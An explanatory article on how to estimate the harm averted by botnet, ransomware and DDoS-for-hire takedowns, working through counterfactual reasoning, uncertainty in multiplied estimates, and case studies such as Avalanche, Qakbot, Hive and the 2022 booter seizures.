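# Estimating the harm averted by botnet takedowns and other preventive interventions

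## What it means to estimate harm that did not happen

Averted harm is the harm that would have occurred without an intervention, minus the harm that did occur. Epidemiologists estimate it when they ask how many deaths a vaccination campaign prevented. Police forces and security companies estimate it when they shut down a criminal computer network and want to know how much its next victims would have lost. The cost of an intervention is fairly easy to add up, since investigators log their hours and agencies know what they paid for equipment and lawyers. The benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on what would have happened if nobody had intervened, and there are no records of that.

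Researchers call what would have happened without an intervention the counterfactual. Because they cannot observe it, they look for a substitute. *Test and Learn*, the UK government's guide for people who evaluate policies, uses a group or time period that the policy did not affect. The problem extends well beyond crime. Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) calls the impossibility of observing the same case both with and without an intervention the fundamental problem of causal inference. Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives four more years after the standard treatment but would have died after one year with a new kind of surgery. Her doctors can observe only the outcome of the standard treatment.

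Medical researchers get round this by comparing large groups of patients. Researchers who study takedowns, in which police or companies seize or disable the servers, domains or accounts that a criminal service depends on, have far fewer cases to compare. *Botnet business models, takedown attempts, and the darkweb market* (Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) analysed the most notable botnet takedowns from 2008 to 2021, 28 in total.

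### How an infection becomes a loss

A botnet is a network of infected computers that an operator controls remotely without the owners' knowledge. Some operators send orders from a central command server. Others have the infected machines pass orders to one another, which makes the botnet harder to build but also harder for police to dismantle. Operators use the machines to send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic until they fail (a distributed denial-of-service, or DDoS, attack). They also sell or rent all or part of a botnet to other criminals.

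The other criminals often want a way into a company's network. A loader is malware that installs other malware, and the last program installed is often ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. The criminals behind Gootloader, malware that police in several countries disabled in November 2026, first infected ordinary WordPress websites and pushed untrustworthy pages up the search rankings. People who clicked on those results landed on sites that spread the malware, and an infection eventually led to a ransomware attack, according to *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* by the Dutch police (Politie, 2026).

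Security Affairs notes that hours or days can pass between the break-in and the encryption. A company that removes the intruder in that time may lose very little. An infection therefore counts only as a possible loss, and the analyst has to estimate how likely that loss was.

Defenders can disrupt a botnet by seizing the operator's servers or by sinkholing, which means redirecting the infected computers' traffic to servers that the defenders run. Sinkholing cuts off the operator and reveals who the victims are. Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003, had no central server to redirect traffic away from. On August 31, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike, working with US and European authorities, isolated more than 15,000 infected computers by feeding them false information about one another until they lost contact with the operator (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running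 botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

The takedown did not clean the infected machines. Malware already on them stays active until somebody removes it, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026). An incomplete takedown may achieve even less. In *Botnets*, Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder (2011) advised defenders to act only when they can cover the whole command infrastructure, because one surviving server may let the operator regain full control.

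### The sum and its four factors

Written out, averted harm is a sum over time:

averted harm = Σₜ (Cₜ − Oₜ)

Here Cₜ is the harm that would have occurred in month *t* without the intervention, and Oₜ is the harm that did occur. The sum can be negative, for instance if a gang's customers move to a more destructive competitor. Only Oₜ can be measured, and the measurements tend to be too low. The FBI's figures for ransomware losses leave out lost business, wages and equipment, and some victims report no amount, according to a footnote in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Strategy* (2024).

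If the gap between Cₜ and Oₜ stays roughly constant for some months and then closes, the sum turns into a product:

averted harm = events averted per month × harm per event × months the effect lasts × share due to this intervention

A perfect counterfactual would already include everything else that changed, so the last factor would be unnecessary. In practice, analysts start from an observed fall in attacks, part of which may be due to a software patch, an arrest in another country or chance.

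Suppose police take down a loader, and an analyst's middle guess for each factor could be as low as half the true value or as high as twice it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks averted per month | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Loss per attack | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Months the effect lasts | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Share due to the takedown | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Averted harm | $1.5 million | $24 million | $384 million |

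The top figure is 256 times the bottom one, although no single guess was off by more than a factor of two. That range is the worst case, where all four errors are in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and their sizes combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of squares. Four typical errors of a factor of two then make a typical error of a factor of four, or $6 million to $96 million. But independence is a generous assumption when one agency picks all four numbers and wants a large total.

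A factor of two is also optimistic for some of these inputs. Even infected computers are hard to count. After its 2013 action against the Citadel botnets, Microsoft counted nearly 1.3 million infected machines in a week when it treated each internet address as one computer, and more than 1.9 million when it used additional identifying data. Plohmann and colleagues judged published botnet sizes reliable only to a very limited degree, and noted that a botnet's danger depends on more than its size.

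Harm per event is even harder to estimate. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns organisations when it learns that ransomware actors have broken in. DeGrazia reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that the agency has sent more than 4,300 warnings since late 2022, "potentially preventing" an estimated $9 billion in damage, or about $2.1 million per warning. The FBI's reported ransomware losses for 2023 were $59.6 million across some 2,825 complaints, or about $21,000 per complaint.

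Two official US sources imply values for a ransomware attack that differ by a factor of about 100. Some of that gap is surely real, because the FBI's figure omits so much. Some may come from assuming that every organisation CISA warned would otherwise have suffered a full attack, when its own staff might have caught the intruder. DeGrazia gives no method for the $9 billion, so we can't tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. A few very large cases could also dominate any average. HIPAA Journal credits a single warning, to a mass transport organisation, with preventing an estimated $350 million attack, which is about 167 times the average per warning.

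The dollar figure for a loss depends on when one values it. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's operator stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency, but the unspent coins were worth about $1.35 million at their peak in January 2025. Some harm also has no obvious price. RUSI's *Ransomware*, a British defence think tank's paper based on interviews with victims and incident responders, covers physical and psychological harm to staff, hospital patients and schoolchildren. A figure that counts only the targeted company's financial losses omits nearly all of this harm.

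The interruption from a takedown can be very short. When police seized websites that sell DDoS attacks, over half of the sites in the first wave were back within a median of one day, though with far fewer visitors, according to *Assessing the Aftermath*. Sality's operator is still at large, and Martin reports that it is unclear whether the operation will stop the botnet from being rebuilt. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues call the success of takedowns mixed and add that researchers understand very little about how the criminal operations respond.

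Attack levels also change for reasons unrelated to an intervention, so a decline after it does not show what share the intervention caused. Ransomware complaints to the FBI dipped in 2022 and rose 18 percent in 2023. Anyone who had shut down a gang just before the dip could have pointed to a nationwide fall in attacks, but would have needed further evidence to claim credit for any particular part of it.

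### Seizures, past losses and averted losses

Takedown announcements contain many numbers, but few measure averted harm. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that in June 2026 authorities neutralised 326 servers and 142 domains in Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware that enables other crimes. These figures measure the work done, but seizing a server averts harm only to the extent that criminals needed it and could not quickly replace it.

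Other numbers describe harm that had already happened. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that the next Endgame action, in November 2026, exposed 6.4 million stolen credentials. The theft was over before the police arrived, but finding the credentials may still avert some harm if their owners change them before anyone uses them. The size of that benefit depends on how many would have led to fraud or a break-in, and 6.4 million is at best a ceiling on that number.

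Sality makes the distinction easy to see because the published figures are so far apart:

- What defenders did: they seized domains and isolated more than 15,000 machines.
- What had already happened: the botnet gave its operator access to up to one million machines at its peak, and investigators have linked more than 11 million internet addresses to it over the years, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Its operator stole at least $150,000.
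- What the operation averted: the Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* contains no figure.

A crude estimate is that the operation averts $19,000 of cryptocurrency theft for every year the operator stays locked out, less whatever the copies of the malware still on people's machines go on stealing. CrowdStrike says these thefts were the botnet's main business for about eight years, so the $150,000 stolen gives a run rate (harm per unit of time before an intervention) of roughly $19,000 a year. The estimate uses that rate, projected forward, as the counterfactual. This is a much more modest benefit than rescuing 11 million computers, which a reader could easily infer from seeing "11 million" next to "disrupted".

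This estimate probably understates the operation's value. It covers only one kind of theft, and the $150,000 is a minimum. It also leaves out the chance that the operator would have rented out or repurposed the 15,000 machines for something worse. This happened on a small scale in February 2022, when Sality attacked a Ukrainian web forum the day after Russia's full-scale invasion. Still, the argument for the takedown's value has to rely on those possibilities, because the recorded thefts are not enough to support it.

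Governments also have trouble distinguishing work done from harm averted. For fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the US Department of Justice set goals of acting on 65 percent of reported ransomware incidents within 72 hours and increasing ransomware seizures and forfeitures by 10 percent. The FBI acted on 47 percent of incidents within 72 hours in 2023, and it beat the seizure target in 2022 by going from a baseline of 13 to 15. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that these metrics "do not capture the effectiveness" of the department's disruptions, and suggested counting disruptions and the decryption keys that victims receive. Counting keys is an improvement because each one goes to an identifiable victim with locked files. Counting disruptions still measures work done, and a department could increase that number every year while ransomware losses also rose.

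### When success looks like a false alarm

When prevention works, the evidence that it was needed disappears. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies spent years fixing software that stored years as two digits and might have failed at the turn of the century. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the threat had been a ruse. Slate pointed out that the quiet New Year could just as easily have meant that the repairs had worked. *Averting Disaster*, a Quiet Babylon blog post on the same episode, describes the symptoms of an overblown response and of a successful one as "exceedingly similar".

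When no harm follows an intervention, critics can question the budget of responders who prevented it, and responders who did nothing useful can claim credit. The absence of harm doesn't show which responders were effective, so evaluators need evidence from places the intervention did not reach, such as organisations that never made the repairs, or from the months before and after it.

### How precise an estimate needs to be

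The acceptable level of this uncertainty depends on what the estimate is for. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* recommends choosing the "most appropriate and proportionate" evaluation approach, and for averted harm the sensible level of precision varies widely.

Someone who wants to thank the investigators behind the hypothetical loader takedown needs to know that attacks fell and that the investigators played a real part in the decline. That person doesn't need to know whether the takedown saved victims $6 million or $96 million, unless they are also paying a bonus based on the amount.

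An agency choosing between seizing servers and arresting operators needs to rank the two methods, and some of the worst errors in estimating harm don't affect the ranking. If both methods target the same kind of ransomware, the loss per attack is the same, so the agency can rank them without knowing whether that loss is $21,000 or $2.1 million. It does need decent evidence on how many attacks each method stops and for how long, and the difference between the methods has to be larger than the error in those two numbers.

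Justifying a takedown's cost requires a dollar figure for averted harm, but only to compare with that cost. If the invented takedown cost $1 million, it paid for itself even at the table's low estimate of $1.5 million in averted harm, and there is little reason to refine the estimate. If it cost $50 million, the table can't show whether it was worth the money, because the middle estimate is below the cost and the high estimate is more than seven times the cost. Economists sometimes ask instead how much harm the operation would have had to avert to be worth its cost, which they call a break-even analysis.

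## What takedown announcements count: Avalanche, Qakbot and Hive

Most takedown announcements give figures for work done and past losses, because police can't yet know how long the disruption will last. The January 2023 announcement of the Hive operation was an exception. The FBI had secretly helped the ransomware gang's victims for about six months beforehand, so it had time to count the people it had helped.

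### Avalanche: blocked domains and bank losses

Avalanche was a network of servers that criminals used to control malware, send phishing emails and recruit money mules, who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts. On November 30, 2016, after a four-year German investigation, police arrested five people, searched 37 premises and seized 39 servers. Hosting companies took another 221 servers offline after receiving abuse notices, according to *Operation Avalanche* (2017) by Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. The authorities also "seized, sinkholed or blocked" more than 800,000 domain names, according to Interpol's *'Avalanche' network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016).

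Even counts of the work done in a takedown can differ. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Dismantling of International Cyber Criminal Infrastructure Known as Avalanche* reports "more than 50" servers taken offline, while the European figures add up to 260. US officials issued the statement while the operation was still going on, which may explain the difference.

The domain count consists largely of names that the criminals might have used later. Avalanche served 20 strains of malware with domain generation algorithms, which keep calculating new lists of domain names. The malware tries to reach its operator at each name. The operator runs the same calculation and needs to register only one name to regain contact, so defenders have to block them all. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute worked out the names for the coming year. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that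 took part in the operation, gives the total as about 832,000 in *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018).

That is an average of about 114 names per strain per day. If the programmers had made the malware generate ten times as many, the authorities would have had to block more than eight million domains. The announcement would have looked far more impressive, even though the takedown would have averted the same amount of harm.

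Each list of domains covered only one year, so the defenders had to repeat the work. They dealt with 840,000 domains in the second round and 854,000 in the third, and by December 2018 Shadowserver put the total at over 2.4 million. Much of the increase came from renewing protection that was about to lapse.

The number of infected machines that contact a sinkhole is a better guide, since criminals could otherwise be controlling those machines. In the first year, about 100,000 internet addresses a day contacted the Avalanche sinkholes. In the second year, after the defenders added the Andromeda botnet, the number was about 1.3 million. In August 2018 Shadowserver bought a single Russian domain that Andromeda machines were still trying to reach. The daily count rose above two million, an increase several times larger than the first-year count for all 832,000 domains.

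The count was still about 1.6 million in December 2018, because people were slow to clean their machines. Sinkholing was therefore still protecting those machines two years after the original raids. But the count doesn't measure how much their owners would have lost without that protection.

Eurojust estimated losses of €6 million from concentrated attacks on online banking in Germany. It put worldwide losses in the hundreds of millions of euros, and warned that the large number of malware families made exact calculation difficult. Both figures describe harm that had already happened. Spread over Avalanche's seven or so years of operation, the German figure comes to less than €1 million a year, and the worldwide figure to at least €29 million, even if "hundreds of millions" means only two hundred million. Using the German figure as the counterfactual for the whole operation because it looks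 more exact would leave out nearly all of the harm.

The investigators had first planned to act in 2015 but postponed the operation to late 2016 to identify the people behind the network. At €29 million a year, a year's delay would have cost victims about that much. An estimate that starts on the day of the raids leaves out those losses. The delay may still have been worthwhile if the arrests made it harder to rebuild Avalanche.

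### Qakbot and Gootloader: losses before the takedown

Qakbot's administrators gave ransomware gangs access to infected computers in return for a share of the ransoms. In August 2023 the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and instructed the infected machines to download a program that uninstalled Qakbot but left any other malware in place. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports more than 700,000 infected computers, about $58 million in ransoms, and almost $9 million in seized cryptocurrency.

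The $58 million is the total of the ransoms that victims paid between October 2021 and April 2023 in attacks for which Qakbot's administrators received a fee. In the Justice Department's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023), an FBI agent describes a file called "payments.txt" on an administrator's computer. It listed ransomware victims, the gangs that had attacked them and the bitcoin that the administrators received for each attack. Their fee was often 10 percent of the ransom. In one chat, for example, an accomplice calculated their cut of 15.61359 bitcoin as 1.561359.

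American Banker's *U.S. and foreign agencies dismantle Qakbot network* reported that the administrators had received $58 million in fees. At 10 percent of that sum, they would have received about $5.8 million. They probably received more, because the rate varied. They took 63.14 bitcoin, or 44 percent, of one 143.5 bitcoin payment.

The $58 million leaves out clean-up costs, the losses of victims who refused to pay, and any ransom for which the administrators recorded no fee. The FBI agent put the losses from malware that Qakbot delivered in the "tens of millions of dollars". Six days later, the headline of the press release mentioned "Hundreds of Millions of Dollars in Damage". The larger figure may cover more years and more kinds of loss, but the department did not explain how it reached that figure.

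The ransom figure still works out to about $3 million a month. Victims would save that much for each month in which the gangs lost the access Qakbot gave them and found no other way in, but that condition is hard to meet.

Adding the seized cryptocurrency to the $58 million would count some of the same money twice, because the wallets held the administrators' share of ransoms. Returning the cryptocurrency would compensate people for past harm, but the process takes time. According to the Justice Department's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware*, prosecutors filed a forfeiture complaint in May 2025, 21 months after the takedown, and were still asking victims to come forward.

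The same kinds of figures appeared in November 2026, when police took down Gootloader. Otto reports that they disabled 14 servers and 218 domains and cleaned 681 infected websites. The Justice Department counted at least 25,000 infected computers, at least 44 ransomware victims in the United States and about $28.8 million in losses since 2018.

| | Qakbot | Gootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Reported amount | $58 million | $28.8 million |
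| What it covers | Ransoms paid | Losses, with no definition given |
| Period | October 2021 to April 2023 | 2018 to November 2026 |
| Amount per year | About $37 million | About $3.5 million |
| Infected computers | 700,000 | 25,000 |
| Amount per infected computer | $83 | $1,152 |

Qakbot's total is only twice Gootloader's, but its annual rate is about ten times as high. Gootloader's loss per infected computer, however, is 14 times Qakbot's, so the number of infected computers is a poor guide to how much harm a takedown could avert. One possible reason for the difference is that Gootloader's operators lured people with fake legal documents, and people looking for legal documents may be more likely to be at work, on a company's network.

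Of these figures, the count of 681 cleaned websites comes closest to measuring averted harm, because each site could have infected more visitors. To estimate that harm, an analyst would need to know how many visitors a typical site infected each month and how often an infection led to a ransomware attack.

### Hive: counting victim by victim

Hive's developers supplied ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and kept 80 percent of each ransom. From June 2021 the gang targeted more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries and collected more than $100 million.

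In July 2022, FBI agents in Tampa gained access to Hive's control panel. This in effect made them another affiliate of the gang, according to *How the FBI prevented $130 million in crypto ransomware attacks* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023). They could see whom Hive was attacking, generate decryption keys and pass them to the victims. By the time the authorities seized Hive's servers in January 2023, the FBI had given keys to over 300 victims under attack and to more than 1,000 earlier victims.

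This spared the FBI most of the guesswork in the usual estimate of averted harm. It had a list of victims, so it knew how many it had helped. Victims who had unlocked their files no longer needed Hive's key, so the FBI didn't have to guess how long the effect would last. Nobody else was giving away Hive's keys, so there was little question about who deserved the credit. The main unknown was how much each victim would have lost without a key.

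The FBI based its Hive figure on ransoms, but officials were inconsistent about whether they had added up demands or payments. The subtitle of the Justice Department's *U.S. Department of Justice Disrupts Hive Ransomware Variant* refers to "Over $130 Million in Ransom Demands". Schmitz (2023), *Justice Department Thwarts 'Hive' Ransomware Scheme*, reprinted the full press release, which also has "$130 million in ransom demanded". But in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, Monaco credited the operation with saving potential victims about $130 million in "ransomware payments", and Fortune repeated that version. A demand is the criminals' opening price, so treating it as an averted payment assumes that every victim would have paid in full.

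Officials also differed on which victims the $130 million covered. *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive* links the figure to the 300 or so victims the FBI had helped since July. In Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023), FBI Director Christopher Wray links it to all 1,300 victims. Garland's version is more plausible, since most of the earlier victims had presumably paid, rebuilt their systems or given up on their files before a key arrived.

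In Garland's version, the average demand was about $433,000, a fifth of the $2.1 million per warning implied by CISA's estimate for its ransomware warnings. Correcting for victims who would have refused to pay would lower the $433,000 further.

Garland mentioned demands of $5 million from a Texas school district, $3 million from a Louisiana hospital and $10 million from a food services company. Those three victims were about 1 percent of the 300, but their demands made up 14 percent of the $130 million. Whether the food company would have paid affects the estimate more than whether twenty average victims would have.

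### From ransom demanded to ransom averted

The ransom that the FBI averted is a sum over the victims who received keys:

ransom averted = Σᵢ (demandᵢ × chance of payingᵢ × share of the demand paidᵢ)

The chance of paying is the probability that victim *i* would have paid without the key. The last term allows for negotiation, because victims who pay often pay less than the gang first demanded. The FBI's figure amounts to setting both terms to 100 percent. If 40 percent of victims would have paid half the demand and the rest nothing, the $130 million falls to $26 million.

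Data from the time support the first of those two assumptions. Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims respond to attacks, reported in *Improved Security and Backups Result in Record Low Number of Ransomware Payments* (2023) that 41 percent of victims paid in 2022, and 37 percent in the last quarter. At 41 percent, the averted ransom is $53 million if those victims would have paid the full demand and $27 million if they would have paid half.

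Coveware did not report how far victims negotiated the demands down, so the 50 percent discount remains a guess. There is some evidence from another gang, Cuba, which collected $43.9 million after demanding more than $74 million, according to FBI figures in The Record's *FBI says the Cuba ransomware gang made $43.9 million from ransom payments*. Cuba therefore collected at most 59 percent of what it demanded. That share reflects both refusals and discounts, because the $74 million includes demands to victims who didn't pay. Applying it to Hive gives $77 million, which is probably too high because the Cuba figures date from before 2022, and more victims were paying then.

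Another way to estimate the averted ransom is to use typical payments instead of the demands. The average payment that Coveware saw in the last quarter of 2022 was $408,644. If 41 percent of the 300 victims had paid that much, Hive would have received another $50 million. But the average had risen 58 percent from the previous quarter, and the earlier average gives only $32 million.

Hive's income is another check. About 1,200 of its victims did not receive a key while under attack, and the gang collected a little over $100 million, an average of about $83,000 per victim, including those who paid nothing. At that rate, the 300 who received keys during an attack would have paid about $25 million.

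This last estimate is probably too low, because Hive may have collected much more than the Justice Department knew about. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a US Treasury analysis of reports from financial institutions, attributes about $96.3 million to only 77 Hive incidents, and it excludes 2021, the year Hive began. The amounts include some attempted payments, and the largest ransoms may be the most likely to appear in such reports. Even so, those 77 incidents are unlikely to account for nearly all of Hive's income.

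| Assumption about the 300 victims | Ransom averted |
|---|---|
| All would have paid the full demand | $130 million |
| They would have paid the same share of demands as Cuba's victims | $77 million |
| 41% would have paid the full demand | $53 million |
| 41% would have paid Coveware's average for late 2022 | $50 million |
| 41% would have paid half the demand | $27 million |
| They would have paid as much on average as Hive's other victims | $25 million |

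The most plausible range is $25 million to $50 million, or a fifth to two fifths of the announced figure. Garland's speech contains another reason to doubt the full $130 million. He said Hive took in over $100 million in its first year, or about $50 million every six months. The FBI could have averted $130 million in payments in six months only if Hive had been on course to earn more than twice as much as before.

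These estimates leave some uncertainties unresolved. Hive's affiliates copied victims' data before encrypting it and threatened to publish it. A decryption key couldn't prevent that, so some victims may have paid even after the FBI helped them. On the other hand, Coveware listed Hive among the gangs most likely to demand a second payment from victims who had already paid, so a victim without a key could have lost more than the first ransom.

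The correction would be larger for a similar operation today. The share of victims who pay fell to a record low of 28 percent in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. At that rate, $130 million in demands would mean $36 million in payments before any discount.

### What the $130 million leaves out

The correction so far leaves out the benefit to victims who would have refused to pay, but a free key may be worth a great deal to them. Without it, they would have had to rebuild their systems, restore what they could from backups and do without the rest. This can cost far more than a ransom. The casino company MGM did not pay the gang that attacked it in 2023 and put its losses at over $100 million, according to *The 2024 Crypto Crime Report* by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

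Victims who would have paid also save more than the ransom if a key gets them working again sooner. In August 2021 a Hive attack forced a hospital in the American Midwest to use paper records and stop accepting new patients during a surge of COVID-19. Wray described a foreign hospital that used an FBI key to restore its systems before negotiations had begun. Kenneth Polite, who led the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said the operation had "likely" saved more in remediation costs, but he gave no figure.

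If the FBI averted between $25 million and $50 million in ransoms, another $270,000 to $350,000 per victim in avoided downtime and recovery costs would bring the total back to the announced $130 million. Savings of that size are plausible for a hospital or a large manufacturer, but much less so for a small clinic. The announced total could therefore be about right as an estimate of all the harm averted, even though it is much too high as an estimate of ransom payments. Nobody has published the recovery costs needed to check this.

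The total also leaves out some victims the FBI helped in other ways. Agents warned one university while an attack was in its early stages, and it removed the intruders before they could encrypt anything. If Hive never sent the university a demand, there was no amount to add. The benefit to the 1,000 earlier victims is also hard to estimate, because a key is worth nothing to a company that has already paid for one but could recover years of work for a company that refused to pay and kept its locked files.

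Wray said that only about 20 percent of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. The FBI could identify and help many of the remaining 80 percent or so because it was watching the gang's control panel. In most takedowns, police can't see a gang's victims this way, so an estimate based on police reports could miss a similar share of the harm.

The $130 million covers only the months before the authorities seized Hive's servers, so its largest omission is the effect of the takedown itself. The seizure may have averted many later attacks, or affiliates may have moved to other gangs within days. The Justice Department did not estimate how much harm the seizure averted.

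The $130 million figure also depends on the choice of counterfactual, because it compares what the FBI did with doing nothing. Another possible comparison is with shutting Hive down in July 2022, which might have spared some victims from being attacked at all. Hive was still attacking new victims in January 2023, about two weeks before the announcement. But an early shutdown may not have been possible, since Garland said investigators had located the servers only very recently.

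### Chainalysis's higher estimate

Chainalysis thinks the FBI's $130 million figure may be too low. It argues that the infiltration probably hurt Hive's affiliates more broadly and may have reduced the number of attacks they could carry out, even with other gangs' ransomware.

Chainalysis estimated the effect by comparing total ransomware payments during the six-month infiltration with a prediction of what they would have been without it. It traced $290.35 million in payments to all gangs. Its statistical models, which used attackers' behaviour in the months before and after, predicted $500.7 million. Chainalysis concluded that the operation may have averted at least $210.4 million in payments, the difference between the two.

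This method can in principle detect effects that a list of rescued victims would miss. But it attributes the entire shortfall to the FBI, and the same Chainalysis report lists several other reasons why ransomware payments fell in 2022. The war in Ukraine disrupted some gangs and turned others towards political attacks. Some victims refused to pay certain gangs for fear of breaking sanctions. Conti, a major gang, was in disarray after somebody leaked its internal chats. Payments in the months before July 2022 may already reflect some of these factors, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

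The months after the infiltration are also an unreliable baseline, because 2023 was a record year. FinCEN found that reported ransomware payments rose 77 percent from 2022, to about $1.1 billion. Part of the increase came from events specific to 2023, such as a mass attack on users of the MOVEit file-transfer software. To the extent that the models treated 2023 as normal, they would have overestimated payments for late 2022. Chainalysis published neither the models nor a margin of error, so it's hard to know how much this matters.

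The size of the estimate is also difficult to explain. If it is right, the FBI averted 42 percent of all the ransomware payments that would otherwise have been made. Hive was the most common ransomware in Coveware's cases in late 2022, but it accounted for only 13.8 percent of them. If its share of payments was similar, it would have collected about $69 million of the expected $500.7 million. Preventing all of those payments would still leave about $141 million of the estimate unexplained.

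For the rest, Hive's affiliates would have had to cut back on their attacks with other ransomware. They did have less money to spend on new attacks, and they had wasted time on victims who no longer needed to pay. But the infiltration was secret, so it couldn't have frightened them into stopping. Coveware also found that affiliates were moving freely between gangs, so one who was earning little from Hive could easily have tried another.

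Payments discovered later could also change the shortfall, shrinking it if they were made during the infiltration months and widening it if they were made in the months around them. Chainalysis had already raised its total for 2022 by 24.1 percent, from $457 million to $567 million, as it identified more of the criminals' cryptocurrency addresses.

The $210.4 million is best understood as a shortfall in ransomware payments with several possible causes. By the victim-by-victim estimate, the FBI's keys account for about $25 million to $50 million of it, or about an eighth to a quarter.

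## Measuring a takedown's effect from attack counts over time

Academic researchers have used the same kind of comparison as Chainalysis to study DDoS-for-hire sites, also called booters, and have published their coefficients and margins of error. A booter lets anyone with a few dollars a month knock other people offline. Its attacks leave traces on machines across the internet, so researchers can count them every week without relying on victims' reports.

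Researchers can estimate a takedown's effect on attack counts with an interrupted time series analysis. They fit the trend and seasonal pattern of the counts and test whether the counts shift when the intervention begins. The counterfactual is the fitted trend and seasonal pattern, continued as if nobody had intervened. Epidemiologists use the method for measures that reach a whole population at once. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates it on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on January 10, 2005. Using 59 months of hospital records, the paper estimates that admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, fell 11 percent below the expected level.

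### How the method works

The analyst first chooses which data series to use, and this choice can decide the result. Many booters use reflection: they send small requests to badly configured servers under the victim's forged address, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booter websites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers before and after the seizures. At the exchange, requests to one type of server used for reflection fell to about a quarter of their previous level. But the study found no significant fall in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack. An estimate of averted harm needs data on attacks reaching victims, because the replies do the damage, not the requests.

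The analyst then decides whether to look for a change that is sudden or gradual, permanent or temporary, immediate or delayed. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise making this choice in advance, based on what is already known about the intervention. An analyst who searches the counts for the best-fitting shape is more likely to mistake a random dip for an effect.

The model for a temporary drop looks like this:

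log(expected attacks in week *t*) = a + c·t + s(month) + b·Xₜ

Here *a* is the starting level, *c* is the trend and *s* is an adjustment for the time of year. Xₜ is 1 in the weeks when the takedown should be having an effect and 0 in all other weeks, so *b* measures the shift. Because the model works with logarithms, the takedown multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^b, which is a percentage change of e^b − 1. A coefficient of −0.1 means about 10 percent fewer attacks, but a coefficient of −0.5 means 39 percent fewer, not 50. The number of attacks averted each week follows from the number observed:

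attacks averted = attacks observed × (e^−b − 1)

Researchers usually fit attack counts with negative binomial regression. The simpler Poisson regression assumes that events are independent and that the variance of the counts equals their average. A Poisson series averaging 45,000 attacks a week would rarely stray more than about 400 from that figure. Real attack counts swing by thousands, partly because one customer can launch many attacks and one new booter can bring in many customers. In a Poisson model, those ordinary swings would look like strong evidence of an effect. The negative binomial has an extra parameter that lets the variance exceed the average, which gives wider and more realistic margins of error. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), a study of earlier police action, used it because attacks are not independent, and used weekly totals because daily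 counts were too volatile.

### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

The most detailed study of a booter takedown is *Assessing the Aftermath*, which Anh Vu and five colleagues published at USENIX Security in August 2025. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. US authorities charged six people, and Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) arrested an 18-year-old. The NCA also ran fake booters that displayed a warning to people who registered.

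Of the 48 booters, 25 came back under new domains and 23 never returned. On May 5, 2023, police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, all of which returned. Nine of the 11 had already lost domains in December. Some operators have kept going for years. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that NightmareStresser lost a domain in 2022, but customers kept using it for hundreds of attacks until the Justice Department seized it in September 2026.

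Vu and colleagues counted attacks in four datasets, all covering July 2021 to June 2023:

- HOPSCOTCH holds 4.6 million records from honeypots, decoy servers that pose as ones suitable for reflection. They record the victim's address without passing the attack on.
- AmpPot holds 9.8 million records from a separate network of honeypots.
- Netscout, a company that defends customers against DDoS attacks, supplied 32.9 million records based on customers' alerts. They cover more kinds of attack than the honeypots do but leave out low-severity ones, so many short booter attacks may be missing.
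- Most booters advertise a running total of their attacks. The researchers visited 207 booters every Monday to collect these totals.

All four datasets show a statistically significant fall in attacks after the December seizures, lasting about six weeks at most. Visits to the returning booters' new sites stayed 80 to 90 percent below the old level for much longer. Measuring web traffic instead of attacks would therefore have made the seizures' effect appear far more lasting.

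### From a coefficient to attacks averted

In HOPSCOTCH, weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to about 25,000. Subtraction gives 20,000 fewer attacks a week, or 120,000 over six weeks, assuming attacks would otherwise have stayed at 45,000.

The regression uses the fitted trend and seasons instead. Its coefficient for the December seizures is −0.499. Since e^−0.499 is 0.607, the takedown reduced attacks to 60.7 percent of the expected number, a drop of 39 percent. With 25,000 attacks a week remaining, this implies that about 41,200 were expected, so the takedown averted about 16,200 attacks a week, or about 97,000 over six weeks.

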